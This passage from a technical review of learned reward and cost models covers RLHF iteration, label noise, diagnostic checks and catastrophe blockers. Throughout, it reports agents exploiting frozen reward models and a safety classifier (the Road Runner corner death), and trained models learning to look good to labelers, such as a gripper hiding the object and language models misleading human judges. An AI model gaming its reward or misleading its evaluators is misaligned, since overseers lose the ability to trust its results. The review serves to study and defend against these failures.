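Each of these rounds also resembles a relearning test with a competent starting policy, since a new policy trains on a fixed reward model. The later reward models, which were trained on answers from both the base model and optimised policies, held up much better than the first.

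Improvement slowed over the rounds and, for most methods, levelled off after three. Exploitation became milder but did not disappear. Wolf and colleagues measured it by comparing the reward model's scores with the labeler's on 2,000 held-out instructions. The gap between the average scores narrowed with each round. Because an average can hide a few badly overrated answers, they also compared the full distributions of scores, and found that the mismatch grew again in every round once the policy had moved far enough. The models were small and the labeler was perfectly consistent, so the number of useful rounds may well differ for larger models and human labels.

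### Reweighting instead of relabeling

All of this requires new labels. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model without any, by giving more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a prompt s with answers a and b, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)\,\pi_i(b \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)\,\pi_1(b \mid s)}$$

where π₁ is the policy that wrote the answers and πᵢ is the current one. If the current policy is twice as likely to write each answer, the pair counts four times as much. If it is half as likely to write each, the pair counts a quarter as much.

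On a summarisation task, the method raised the rate at which a large reward model preferred the generated summaries to reference summaries, from 63% to 74%. These figures are averages over three runs of a model with 1 billion parameters. When GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial language model, provided the labels and judged the results, the rate rose from 57% to 70%.

Reweighting may explain only part of these gains. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, so that each stage used the previous stage's policy as its reference. In a single-run comparison, standard training scored 59.6%, changing only the reference raised this to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore appeared without any refitting.

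The weights they used were also much flatter than the theory requires. Raw weights for long answers are extreme, so they raised the weights to the power of 0.001. For example, if two answers have 50 tokens (words or parts of words) each and the current policy gives every token half its old probability, the pair's raw weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and its flattened weight is 0.93. The guarantee that the fitted model approaches the best one for the current policy applies to the raw weights. With the flattened weights, the refitted reward model still learns mostly from the original mixture of answers.

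Reweighting can help when the labels already contain the needed information but the reward model is too simple to fit all of them well. In the Pong failure, hardly any early clips showed a point won, and reweighting cannot add more. If the few that existed were given large weights, the reward model would depend heavily on them. For example, if 990 labels have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100, a standard formula for the effective number of labels, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 39. If two of those ten labels are wrong, the refitted model may be worse than the original.

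The method is also harder to apply to games and robots than to language models. A language model's prompts come from a fixed set, so their probabilities cancel in the formula. But a clip of a game starts wherever the policy has taken the agent, and the change in how often the agent reaches that state is much harder to compute.

New labels on current behaviour can supply the missing evidence. They can also correct the reward model where it overvalues behaviour that appeared only after the first labels, such as the near misses in Hero, but they can't correct the labelers' mistakes.

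In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model without new labels or reweighting. Their reward model receives the policy's internal activations as an extra input so that it can follow changes in the policy. After each training step, they train it on the answers it scored highest and lowest for a prompt, as if a labeler had preferred the higher-scored one. They update only a small part of the network to save computation. The method raised win rates by 5 to 8 percentage points on a chatbot benchmark. However, the reward model learns from its own rankings, so if it ranks an exploitative answer first, the update trains it to prefer that answer. The method therefore can't replace labels as a check on exploitation.

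### How a policy shapes its own reward model

With online labeling, the policy produces the clips used to refit the reward model. This loop helps labelers catch exploitation, but in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe how it can also fail.

The policy moves towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. The next refit may correct that error, but by then most of the new data comes from a narrow range of behaviour, and the model can become less accurate elsewhere. The policy then moves towards other behaviour that the model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse, in which the policy keeps exploiting one error after another and never reaches the behaviour the labelers want.

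Their analysis treats training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by refitting. A policy that took the response into account would follow the usual gradient plus a second term, which measures how its behaviour changes the reward model's future parameters. Standard training leaves that term out. In the simplest case, where a labeler gives each output y a score U(y), a practical approximation of the corrected objective is

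$$r(y) - c\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(y) \rVert^2$$

Here r(y) is the predicted reward, c sets the strength of the correction, and the squared gradient measures how far a training step on y would move the model's prediction for y. Suppose one output has a predicted reward of 5 but should have 2, and another has a predicted reward of 4, which is correct. Standard training favours the first. With c = 0.1 and a squared gradient of 4, the first falls to 5 − 0.1 × (5 − 2) × 4 = 3.8 and the second stays at 4, so the policy favours the second. Gauthier and colleagues call this foresighted policy optimization.

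The formula requires the labeler's score for every output, but developers who had those scores would not need a reward model. The researchers therefore propose a substitute that compares the last two versions of the reward model. If a refit lowers an output's predicted reward, the model was probably overrating that output, and the policy receives a further penalty for it.

The version with true scores was tested on an artificial task in which the policy had to find one good point in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 outputs, five of which were new in each iteration. With standard training, the policy approached the good point and then drifted away, but with the correction it reached the point.

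They then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters for 500 iterations and had another model compare its answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions with those from a standard run. The version with access to the labeler's judgments won 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. The substitute, the only version a developer could use in practice, won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. This small advantage comes from one training run per method, so a different random seed might reverse it. The labeler also favoured answers to which a frozen language model assigned high probability, whereas the final comparison favoured truthful ones.

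The correction also depends on accurate labels. In the exact version of the theory, an output earns a bonus if training on it would make the reward model more likely to overrate it. A policy that accounts for this effect could gain by producing behaviour that labelers tend to misjudge.

Simpler changes also prevented most of the collapse in the artificial task. Standard training largely avoided it when the reward model had two layers of 256 units. Extending the memory from 50 outputs to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every output from the run brought standard training close to the good point. A few thousand preference labels take up little storage, and refitting a small reward network on all of them takes little compute. Developers can therefore try a larger reward model and a complete label history before adding a new penalty to the policy's objective.

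## Telling exploitation apart from other faults

New labels, a larger reward model or a different learning algorithm can each raise a poor score, but only if they address its cause. Ibarz and colleagues distinguished four causes:

1. The reward model does not fit its labels.
2. The agent fails to maximise the predicted reward.
3. The labels contain mistakes.
4. The labeler wants something other than the true reward.

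A synthetic labeler that always answers correctly rules out labeling mistakes and differing aims as causes of a fault, leaving only the reward model's fit and the agent's learning to check.

Exploitation can happen without any of these faults. In the frozen Atari runs, the labels matched the game score and the agent maximised the predicted reward all too well. The reward model was wrong about behaviour that its labels did not cover. Each problem leaves different evidence:

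| Fault | What to measure | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit to the labels | Accuracy on labels kept out of training | Many errors, even on clearly different clips |
| Agent does not maximise the reward | Predicted reward of the agent and of a good demonstration | The agent's stays flat or well below the demonstration's |
| Mistaken labels | Answers to the same pairs, asked twice | Many answers change |
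| Labeler wants something else | The labeler's opinion of the behaviour, and the true score | The labeler is satisfied but the score is low |
| Exploitation | Predicted reward, and new judgments of current behaviour | Predicted reward rises but the judgments do not improve |

### Why training loss misleads

Training loss is hard to compare across games as a measure of fit because it depends heavily on the share of ties. Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 on a tie, so the lowest possible average is 0.69 times the share of ties. That minimum is 0.07 in a game where one pair in ten is a tie and 0.55 where eight in ten are, so a loss that is perfect in the second game would be very poor in the first.

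Ibarz and colleagues compared the reward model's loss in each game with its lower bound. The loss was fairly close to the bound in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and 50 to 100% above it in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest. In Enduro the loss was more than four times the bound, yet the agent averaged about 1,200 points, compared with 641 for the human expert.

Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so two almost identical clips can differ by a single point. The synthetic labeler then prefers the clip with the higher score. The reward model could not learn these tiny differences, but it did learn the important events, such as crashes.

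A hypothetical example gives a similar ratio. Suppose 10% of pairs are ties, 30% are nearly equal and 60% are clearly different. A model gives even odds on the ties and near-ties, and assigns 95% probability to the right answer on the rest, which is the most the standard formula allows. Its average loss is 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31, or 4.4 times the bound, although it ranks every clearly different pair correctly.

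A low loss can be just as misleading. The reward models for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye had losses near the bound, but agents badly exploited the frozen versions of both. Many of the compared pairs in these games were ties, which a model can fit by predicting the same reward for everything.

Labels kept out of training are a better test of the reward model. Both Atari studies set aside a fraction 1/e of their labels, about 2,500 of the 6,800 in a full 2018 run. If the loss is much higher on these labels than on the training labels, the model is memorising. Ibarz and colleagues strengthened the penalty on large network weights when the gap between the two losses exceeded 50% and relaxed it when the gap fell below 10%. But the reserved clips come from the same behaviour as the training clips, so they can't reveal errors on behaviour that neither set contains.

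### Plotting predicted against true reward

Developers can compare the reward model with the true reward directly on a benchmark. Ibarz and colleagues froze the policy and reward model from a successful run and let the agent play. They totaled the predicted reward and the true reward over stretches of 25 steps (1.7 seconds) and 1,000 steps (about 67 seconds), then plotted one total against the other. If the reward model is right, the points lie on a straight line. The line's slope and height don't matter, because comparisons don't determine the reward's scale or zero point.

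With synthetic labels, the learned reward was reasonably close to a linear function of the game score in most games, so Ibarz and colleagues ruled out poor fit as the main cause of low scores. The match was generally better over 1,000 steps than over 25. In Qbert, the reward from a model trained on human labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over 25 steps, but it matched the score well over 1,000. Hero was similar.

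Badly timed rewards are one reason why the plot with longer stretches looks better. Suppose a reward model gives 1 for reaching towards a key, ten steps before the game gives 1 for picking it up. A boundary between two 25-step stretches separates the two rewards 40% of the time (10/25), and each separation puts two points off the line. With 1,000-step stretches, this happens 1% of the time, so the plot looks almost perfect even though the model rewards the wrong moment.

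An agent that exploited the early reward by reaching and withdrawing every two seconds would collect about 33 units of predicted reward but no true reward in 1,000 steps. Its point would lie far from the line even on the long plot. The plot should therefore include both the suspected agent and the agent that supplied the labels, and developers should check the 25-step version before they freeze a model.

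### Agents that fail to maximise the reward

A sound reward model doesn't help an agent that can't find the behaviour it rewards. One test is to compute the predicted reward of a good demonstration. If it is well above the agent's, the agent has failed to maximise the reward. Another is to train the same algorithm on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents with published scores from such training:

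| Game | Expert's average score | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, even the agent trained on the true reward scored less than a seventh of the expert's points, so a better reward model alone would probably not close much of the gap to the expert. In Hero, the agent trained on the true reward scored three times as many points as the one trained on the learned reward, which suggests that the reward model was at fault. The comparison puts the learned reward at a disadvantage, since the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the other agent received the true reward at every step.

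A software fault can look like a hard task. Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score slightly differently in the expert's recordings than in the agent's own frames. They found by accident that this mismatch cut scores to zero in the games that relied most on the recordings, a problem that new labels would not have fixed.

The reward model can also make learning slow without being wrong. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied language models trained by policy gradient, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely in small steps. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

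$$\text{Var}[\,r(y)\,]^{-1/3}$$

where the variance measures how widely the predicted reward r varies among answers y that the starting policy is likely to give. For example, a model that scores three equally likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them exactly as a model that scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Its variance is 2,500 times smaller, so the theorem's minimum time is about 14 times as long.

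Rescaling all rewards fixes a reward model whose outputs are uniformly small, but not one that separates other behaviour well and gives nearly the same reward to everything the current agent does. Razin and colleagues showed that one language model can learn quickly and another slowly from the same reward model. Developers of game and robot agents can check for the second problem without new labels by computing how much the predicted reward varies among the agent's latest clips.

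### Mistaken labels

Between 5 and 10% of the human labels that Ibarz and colleagues collected were wrong. To measure the effect of such mistakes, they added wrong answers to synthetic labels at several rates. Mistakes at the human rate had little effect in most games but significantly lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge. Both Atari studies built an allowance for one random answer in ten into the reward model. A random choice between two clips is right half the time, so this allowance covers an error rate of only 5%, the low end of the human range.

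Ties may explain why Montezuma's Revenge was so sensitive. Suppose 90% of 6,800 pairs are ties, and the labeler wrongly picks a winner in one of every 20 ties. The reward model receives 306 false preferences alongside 680 pairs with a real difference. If only 10% of the pairs were ties, it would receive 34 false preferences alongside 6,120 pairs with a real difference.

Later work also found that the same rate of labeling errors does much more damage in some tasks than in others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learned a model of harm from preference labels and measured how far its predictions were from the true values. With 10% of labels wrong, the distance rose from 16.8 to 36.8 in a robot navigation task, but only from 5.9 to 7.3 in a driving task.

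Adding mistakes to synthetic labels also helps to separate labeling errors from differing aims. If synthetic labels with the human error rate produce an agent as poor as the one trained on human labels, mistakes are enough to explain the result. If the agent does well, the human labelers probably had a different aim.

An error rate above 50% is also a strong hint that labelers are judging by a different standard from the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the true reward in two datasets of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of pairs in the first dataset and 55% in the second. The paper calls this noise, but random guesses would be wrong only half the time. If there are many pairs and the true reward is recorded correctly, the labelers in the first dataset were probably using a different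 standard.

Accuracy is a poor way to detect labeling mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped a known share of the labels used to train reward models for language. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in predicted reward between the better and worse answers is a more sensitive measure. It fell by half when 16% of labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were wrong for one with 2 billion. Mistakes concentrated on close pairs, where people are most likely to make them, did far more damage than the same number on easy pairs.

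Asking the same questions again is a more direct check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends it after finding that identical content had received ratings across the entire scale. Developers can show some pairs of clips again a few days later, with left and right reversed. If the answers often change, that suggests people answered carelessly or the clips were too hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues suspected that clips were too hard to judge in Qbert, where agents trained on human labels never got past the first level. They found that people needed some time just to understand a very short clip, so longer clips may reduce mistakes more than extra labels would.

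### Labelers with other aims

A reward model can learn the wrong task even from consistent labels. Punishing deaths in Montezuma's Revenge made the agent passive, since an agent that does little seldom dies. Plots of predicted against true reward showed poor alignment in that game and in Pong and Breakout, where the labeler valued hitting the ball more than scoring.

The "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetition came from attempts to encourage exploration. Ibarz and colleagues examined the human labels and found that the labeler preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. If walking towards a ladder earns reward, for instance, an agent can repeatedly approach it and step back without ever climbing.

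New labels don't help, because the labeler sees the agent walk towards the ladder and approves again. The remedy is to change the instructions, for example by asking labelers to judge what the agent has achieved rather than where it seems to be heading. Another option is to use expert demonstrations, which Ibarz and colleagues found guided exploration consistently.

A low true score isn't always a sign of a fault. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars, although the game rewards overtaking them. The agent stayed level with them for much of each episode, but its game score wouldn't measure how well it had learned to do this. They also removed a penalty from the true reward of the robot tasks because it depended on the turning forces at the joints, which a person watching a video can't see.

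### Checks without a true reward

Most practical tasks have no true score, so developers have to check the reward model with new human judgments. They can do this at regular intervals during training:

1. Draw random clips from the current policy and pair them with clips from an earlier version. Ask people to compare them without saying which is which, and keep these labels out of the reward model's training data.
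2. Draw more pairs from the clips with the highest predicted reward, and compute the reward model's accuracy on them separately.
3. Plot the predicted reward of each version of the policy beside the share of comparisons it wins. If the predicted reward keeps rising while new versions stop beating old ones, suspect exploitation.

At 750 labels an hour, 100 comparisons take eight minutes. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 55 wins to 45 doesn't show improvement. Some comparisons should cover whole episodes, because an endless Pong rally looks like competent play in a 1.7-second clip, and a viewer needs the full game to see that nobody scores.

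The second step matters because, as Wolf and colleagues pointed out, an average can hide errors at high predicted rewards, where training pushes the agent.

The predicted reward alone is not evidence of progress. Wu used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers from a language model. Even when a reward model was trained with half its labels swapped, the answers it chose scored higher as the number of candidates grew, though they were no better than randomly chosen ones.

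With online labeling, an error in the reward model can easily last until the next batch of labels arrives, so a brief divergence between predicted reward and human judgments isn't a reason to abandon the run. Ibarz and colleagues saw such episodes. If the divergence continues after several batches, the new labels are not correcting it.

A rising success rate can also hide exploitation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using the frozen reward model Robometer. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

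Robometer had seemed accurate because, given a random success and a random failure by the untrained policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most of the failures were attempts that achieved little, and these were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

The formula for training with a penalty on moving away from the starting policy explains why both outcomes grew. Under the best policy for that objective, the share of an outcome with reward r is proportional to

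$$\text{initial share} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. Successes had an average reward of 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every outcome earned exactly its average reward and 1/β were 2, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. Both would displace the low-scoring failures.

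Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Sort the attempts into successes, failures on the wrong object and other failures. A person can do this from video.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Expect wrong-object failures to increase if their average score is higher than that of the attempts they would replace.

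The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, the check correctly flagged a failure that grew from 20% to 69% of attempts. The check needed 120 to 512 labeled attempts, while a training run takes 5,040. However, it covers only failures that the starting policy already produces. An untrained Atari agent, for example, would probably show few of the near misses that ruined the frozen runs.

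A small number of verified answers may be enough to prevent exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the verdicts of an evaluator model. Accuracy rose at first and later collapsed while the reward kept increasing. Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Developers can also stop training early. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop, and got better results than with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

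### When the clip misleads the labeler

These human checks assume that people can tell good behaviour from bad. In its 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

Online labeling can't correct this error, because the labeler approves the trick each time it appears in a clip, and the next refit reinforces its high reward. The checks above would also pass, because the predicted reward and the new human judgments rise together. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

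*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what happens when labelers see only part of the behaviour. It says an agent shows "deceptive inflation", relative to another policy, when it looks better overall and people overestimate its behaviour more. The gripper is an example. The paper proves that if training on such labels produces a policy that looks best to the labelers but isn't, then compared with a truly best policy it must show deceptive inflation, sacrifice real performance to make its good work more visible, or both.

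Language models can mislead people in a similar way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the results were correct, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After training, the share of results that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

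The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. The programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was probably the cause.

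More recent studies suggest that the problem persists. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while misleading statements became more common. In Wu's 2026 study, fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their preferences. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Asking labelers to justify their choices is therefore a weak safeguard against mistaken labels.

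A better safeguard is to give some labelers more time and more information than the clip contains, such as a second camera angle, the object's final position or the whole episode. If their judgments increasingly differ from those of ordinary labelers as training continues, the agent is probably learning to look good. Wen and colleagues could measure the gap in their programming task because the problems came with an average of 34 tests each, far more than the two or three that a judge typically wrote.

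## Learned cost models and action blockers

A reward model combines everything a labeler cares about into one number, so an agent can make up for some harm by doing more of the task. Developers who don't want that tradeoff can use labels to train a separate cost model that predicts harm or rule-breaking. They can then often write the task reward by hand and learn only the cost.

A cost model can be frozen or refitted, just like a reward model. Its dangerous errors are underestimates, rather than overestimates as in a reward model, because the agent benefits when the model predicts too little cost.

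### Reward under a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that earns the most reward while its expected cost per episode stays within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. Most methods turn the limit into a price, and train the agent to maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

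The multiplier β sets how much extra reward the agent must earn to justify one more unit of cost. The algorithm adjusts it during training:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \beta + \alpha\,(C - d)\big)$$

where C is the cost of recent episodes and α is a step size. With a limit of 20 and a step size of 0.01, episodes that cost 30 raise the multiplier by 0.1, and episodes that cost 15 lower it by 0.05.

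A multiplier that is too high makes the agent passive. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) trained teams of agents to fight StarCraft battles, with lost units as the cost. When they fixed the multiplier at five times the value that weighs cost and reward equally, the agents avoided combat and never won.

### Harm that the cost model misses

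Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes through a workshop, and the cost limit is zero. The last two columns show the reward minus β times the predicted cost. All the numbers are invented.

| Route | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost | β = 0 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long way round | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Between the workers | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Through a glass door that no labeled clip shows | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

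With a multiplier of 0, the two harmful routes tie. With a multiplier of 5, the agent avoids the route between the workers, but the glass door scores highest by three points. The agent gains reward there without a penalty, because the multiplier raises the penalty only for harms that the model recognises.

No multiplier can fix this. Shmueli and Shperberg show why with a similar two-action example. Every episode exceeds the limit, so a multiplier set from measured cost grows forever. The agent still chooses the harmful action, because any multiplier times a predicted cost of zero is zero. Measuring the cost at least reveals the violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the multiplier follows the predicted cost, so a harm that the model missed would not raise the multiplier.

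### Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari

Constrained training still lets the agent cause harm while it learns. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted to prevent every catastrophe from the start, so they had a person screen the agent's actions before they reached the game.

A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained an image classifier to imitate these decisions, setting its threshold so that it should miss no catastrophes, even if it also blocked some harmless actions. The frozen classifier took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

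| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the bat close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In all three games, a player can avoid the catastrophe at the last moment, so the person had to recognise danger but did not need to play well.

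Saunders and colleagues also tried removing the block after the human phase and keeping only a penalty. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because it kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A cost model that only penalises the agent has the same weakness, whereas a blocker works even when the agent forgets.

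### The Road Runner exploit

The Road Runner result in the table comes from a classifier that was repaired after an earlier version failed. The agent had a strong incentive to find faults in the earlier version because dying at the right moment on the first level lets the player repeat part of that level. An agent that has not yet mastered the second level can score more this way than by moving on.

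The early classifier blocked the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare at first, apart from a few brief spikes. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. In a test lasting a few million frames, this classifier would probably have seemed nearly safe.

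Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier. After they retrained it, the average death rate fell 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

This is clear evidence that an agent can exploit a frozen classifier, just as new agents exploited the frozen reward models in Hero and two other Atari games. It is weaker evidence about online labeling, because the repair corrected old labels and added none on the states the agent had newly reached. Saunders and colleagues presumed that the corner had fooled the classifier because it looked unlike other positions. Cleaner labels may have taught the classifier a more general sign of danger, such as the coyote being close. The retrained network may also have had different blind spots that the agent had not yet found.

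A direct test would compare the corrected classifier with one that also trained on labelled frames from the corner. Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the person back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour shifts, but did not try it.

Further labeling sessions could take a lot of human time. The time needed is the time per frame, multiplied by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, the number of frames per catastrophe rose to about 100,000, so collecting another 120 examples would take about 110 days of constant watching. A developer who keeps collecting labels for a blocker therefore has to be selective about which frames to label, for example by calling the person back only when the agent enters unfamiliar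 states.

### Learning costs from judgments of safety

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method that assumes developers know the task reward and the cost limit but not the cost itself. After each round of practice, an evaluator looks at selected trajectories, cut into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it.

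The method gives every state the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the states. If a state appears g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the classifier's best estimate that the state is safe is

$$\frac{g}{g + b}$$

A state has a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0 and its cost is 1. A harmless state that often comes just before a crash might appear in three safe segments and five unsafe ones. Its estimate is then 3/8, so its cost is also 1.

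The errors in the learned cost are therefore all on the side of caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within the limit on the true cost. However, the proof assumes that the labels cover every state, so the guarantee no longer holds for an agent that reaches new states after labeling stops.

RLSF sends a trajectory to the evaluator if enough of its states are new. It converts each state into a short binary code that similar states share, and counts the state as new if no labeled trajectory contains that code. Requests become rarer as the agent finds fewer new states. With about 2,000 trajectories per method, this rule worked better than choosing trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. The classifier was also less accurate on novel trajectories than on familiar ones, as expected under distribution shift.

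Among the alternatives in the RLSF comparison, asking for fewer labels over time worked better than asking at a constant rate. Lee and colleagues had found little difference between such schedules for reward models. Each RLSF result averages only three runs, so the disagreement may not mean much.

When RLSF kept only about the last two rounds of feedback, its agents became too cautious. Chirra and colleagues suggest that the classifier forgot earlier states and that some of the resulting errors were not self-correcting. The agent avoids states where the predicted cost is too high, just as it avoids states that a reward model undervalues, so new labels seldom remove needless caution.

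### How well the learned costs worked

The benchmark had 11 simulated robot tasks, and a program with access to the true cost acted as the evaluator. The table compares some of RLSF's averages over six runs with the best single run of an agent trained on the true cost. Where the limit is zero, the cost is the percentage of steps that broke the rule.

| Task | Limit | Return with true cost | Cost with true cost | Return with RLSF | Cost with RLSF |
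|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circling | 0 | 45.3 | 0.4% | 36.4 | 1.9% |
| Half-Cheetah with a speed limit | 0 | 2,787 | 0.42% | 2,113 | 0.06% |
| Walker with a speed limit | 0 | 2,947 | 0.16% | 2,783 | 0.05% |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 40 | 26.2 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 35.1 |
| Car robot, reaching a goal | 40 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 41.3 |
| Point robot, pushing a block | 35 | 6.0 | 26.1 | 2.7 | 30.5 |

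In seven of the 11 tasks, RLSF reached at least about 80% of the return of the best true-cost run. It also did better overall than two competing methods that received feedback on every trajectory.

The method used many labels in the goal and pushing tasks, where contacts with obstacles are so brief that the evaluator judged every step separately. The point robot's goal task took about 7.9 million judgments, from 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. A person could supply that many only by marking whole stretches of video at once. Chirra and colleagues did not test human evaluators, whose mistakes would also break the rule that unsafe states never appear in segments marked safe.

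### Moving a learned cost to another agent

Chirra and colleagues also froze the cost function learned with the simple point robot and used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, from scratch. They had left the robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost model's inputs, so the model relied only on sensors that detect obstacles, boundaries and the goal.

| Doggo's task | Cost function | Return | Cost |
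|---|---|---|---|
| Circling, limit 0 | True | 2.69 | 0.63% |
| Circling, limit 0 | Transferred and frozen | 2.00 | 0.18% |
| Reaching a goal, limit 40 | True | 1.45 | 40.9 |
| Reaching a goal, limit 40 | Transferred and frozen | 1.20 | 37.3 |

Without any new feedback, the frozen cost kept Doggo about as safe as the true cost did, but with some loss of return. This supports freezing, but the evidence comes from only three runs per task, and neither Doggo agent was very good at reaching the goal compared with the point robot, which had earned a return of about 25. A more capable robot would be a stronger test of the frozen cost.

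Saunders and colleagues also applied the Pong blocker to agents with different networks and a different learning algorithm, and to one they had previously rewarded for entering the danger zone. It blocked every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game. The danger zone was a fixed area of the screen and easy to recognise however an agent behaved, so new agents were unlikely to find a catastrophic action that the blocker would miss.

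In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), a robot learned from demonstrations to avoid four cups. It still avoided them when the researchers reused the learned constraint unchanged with a different start and goal.

Transfer is riskier when the new agent moves differently. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) showed in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraints inferred from safe demonstrations mark the states from which failure is inevitable, as well as the failures themselves. Which states those are depends on how the agent moves. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so its demonstrations could teach that 30 metres from a tree is safe. A heavier vehicle that brakes half as hard at the same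 speed needs 50 metres and would crash from 30 metres away.

RLSF avoids much of this problem because its evaluator marks states in which harm is already happening, and a collision counts as harm whichever robot is involved. The Pong blocker learned from a person who intervened just before the harm, but every later agent controlled the same bat.

### Frozen and updated cost models compared

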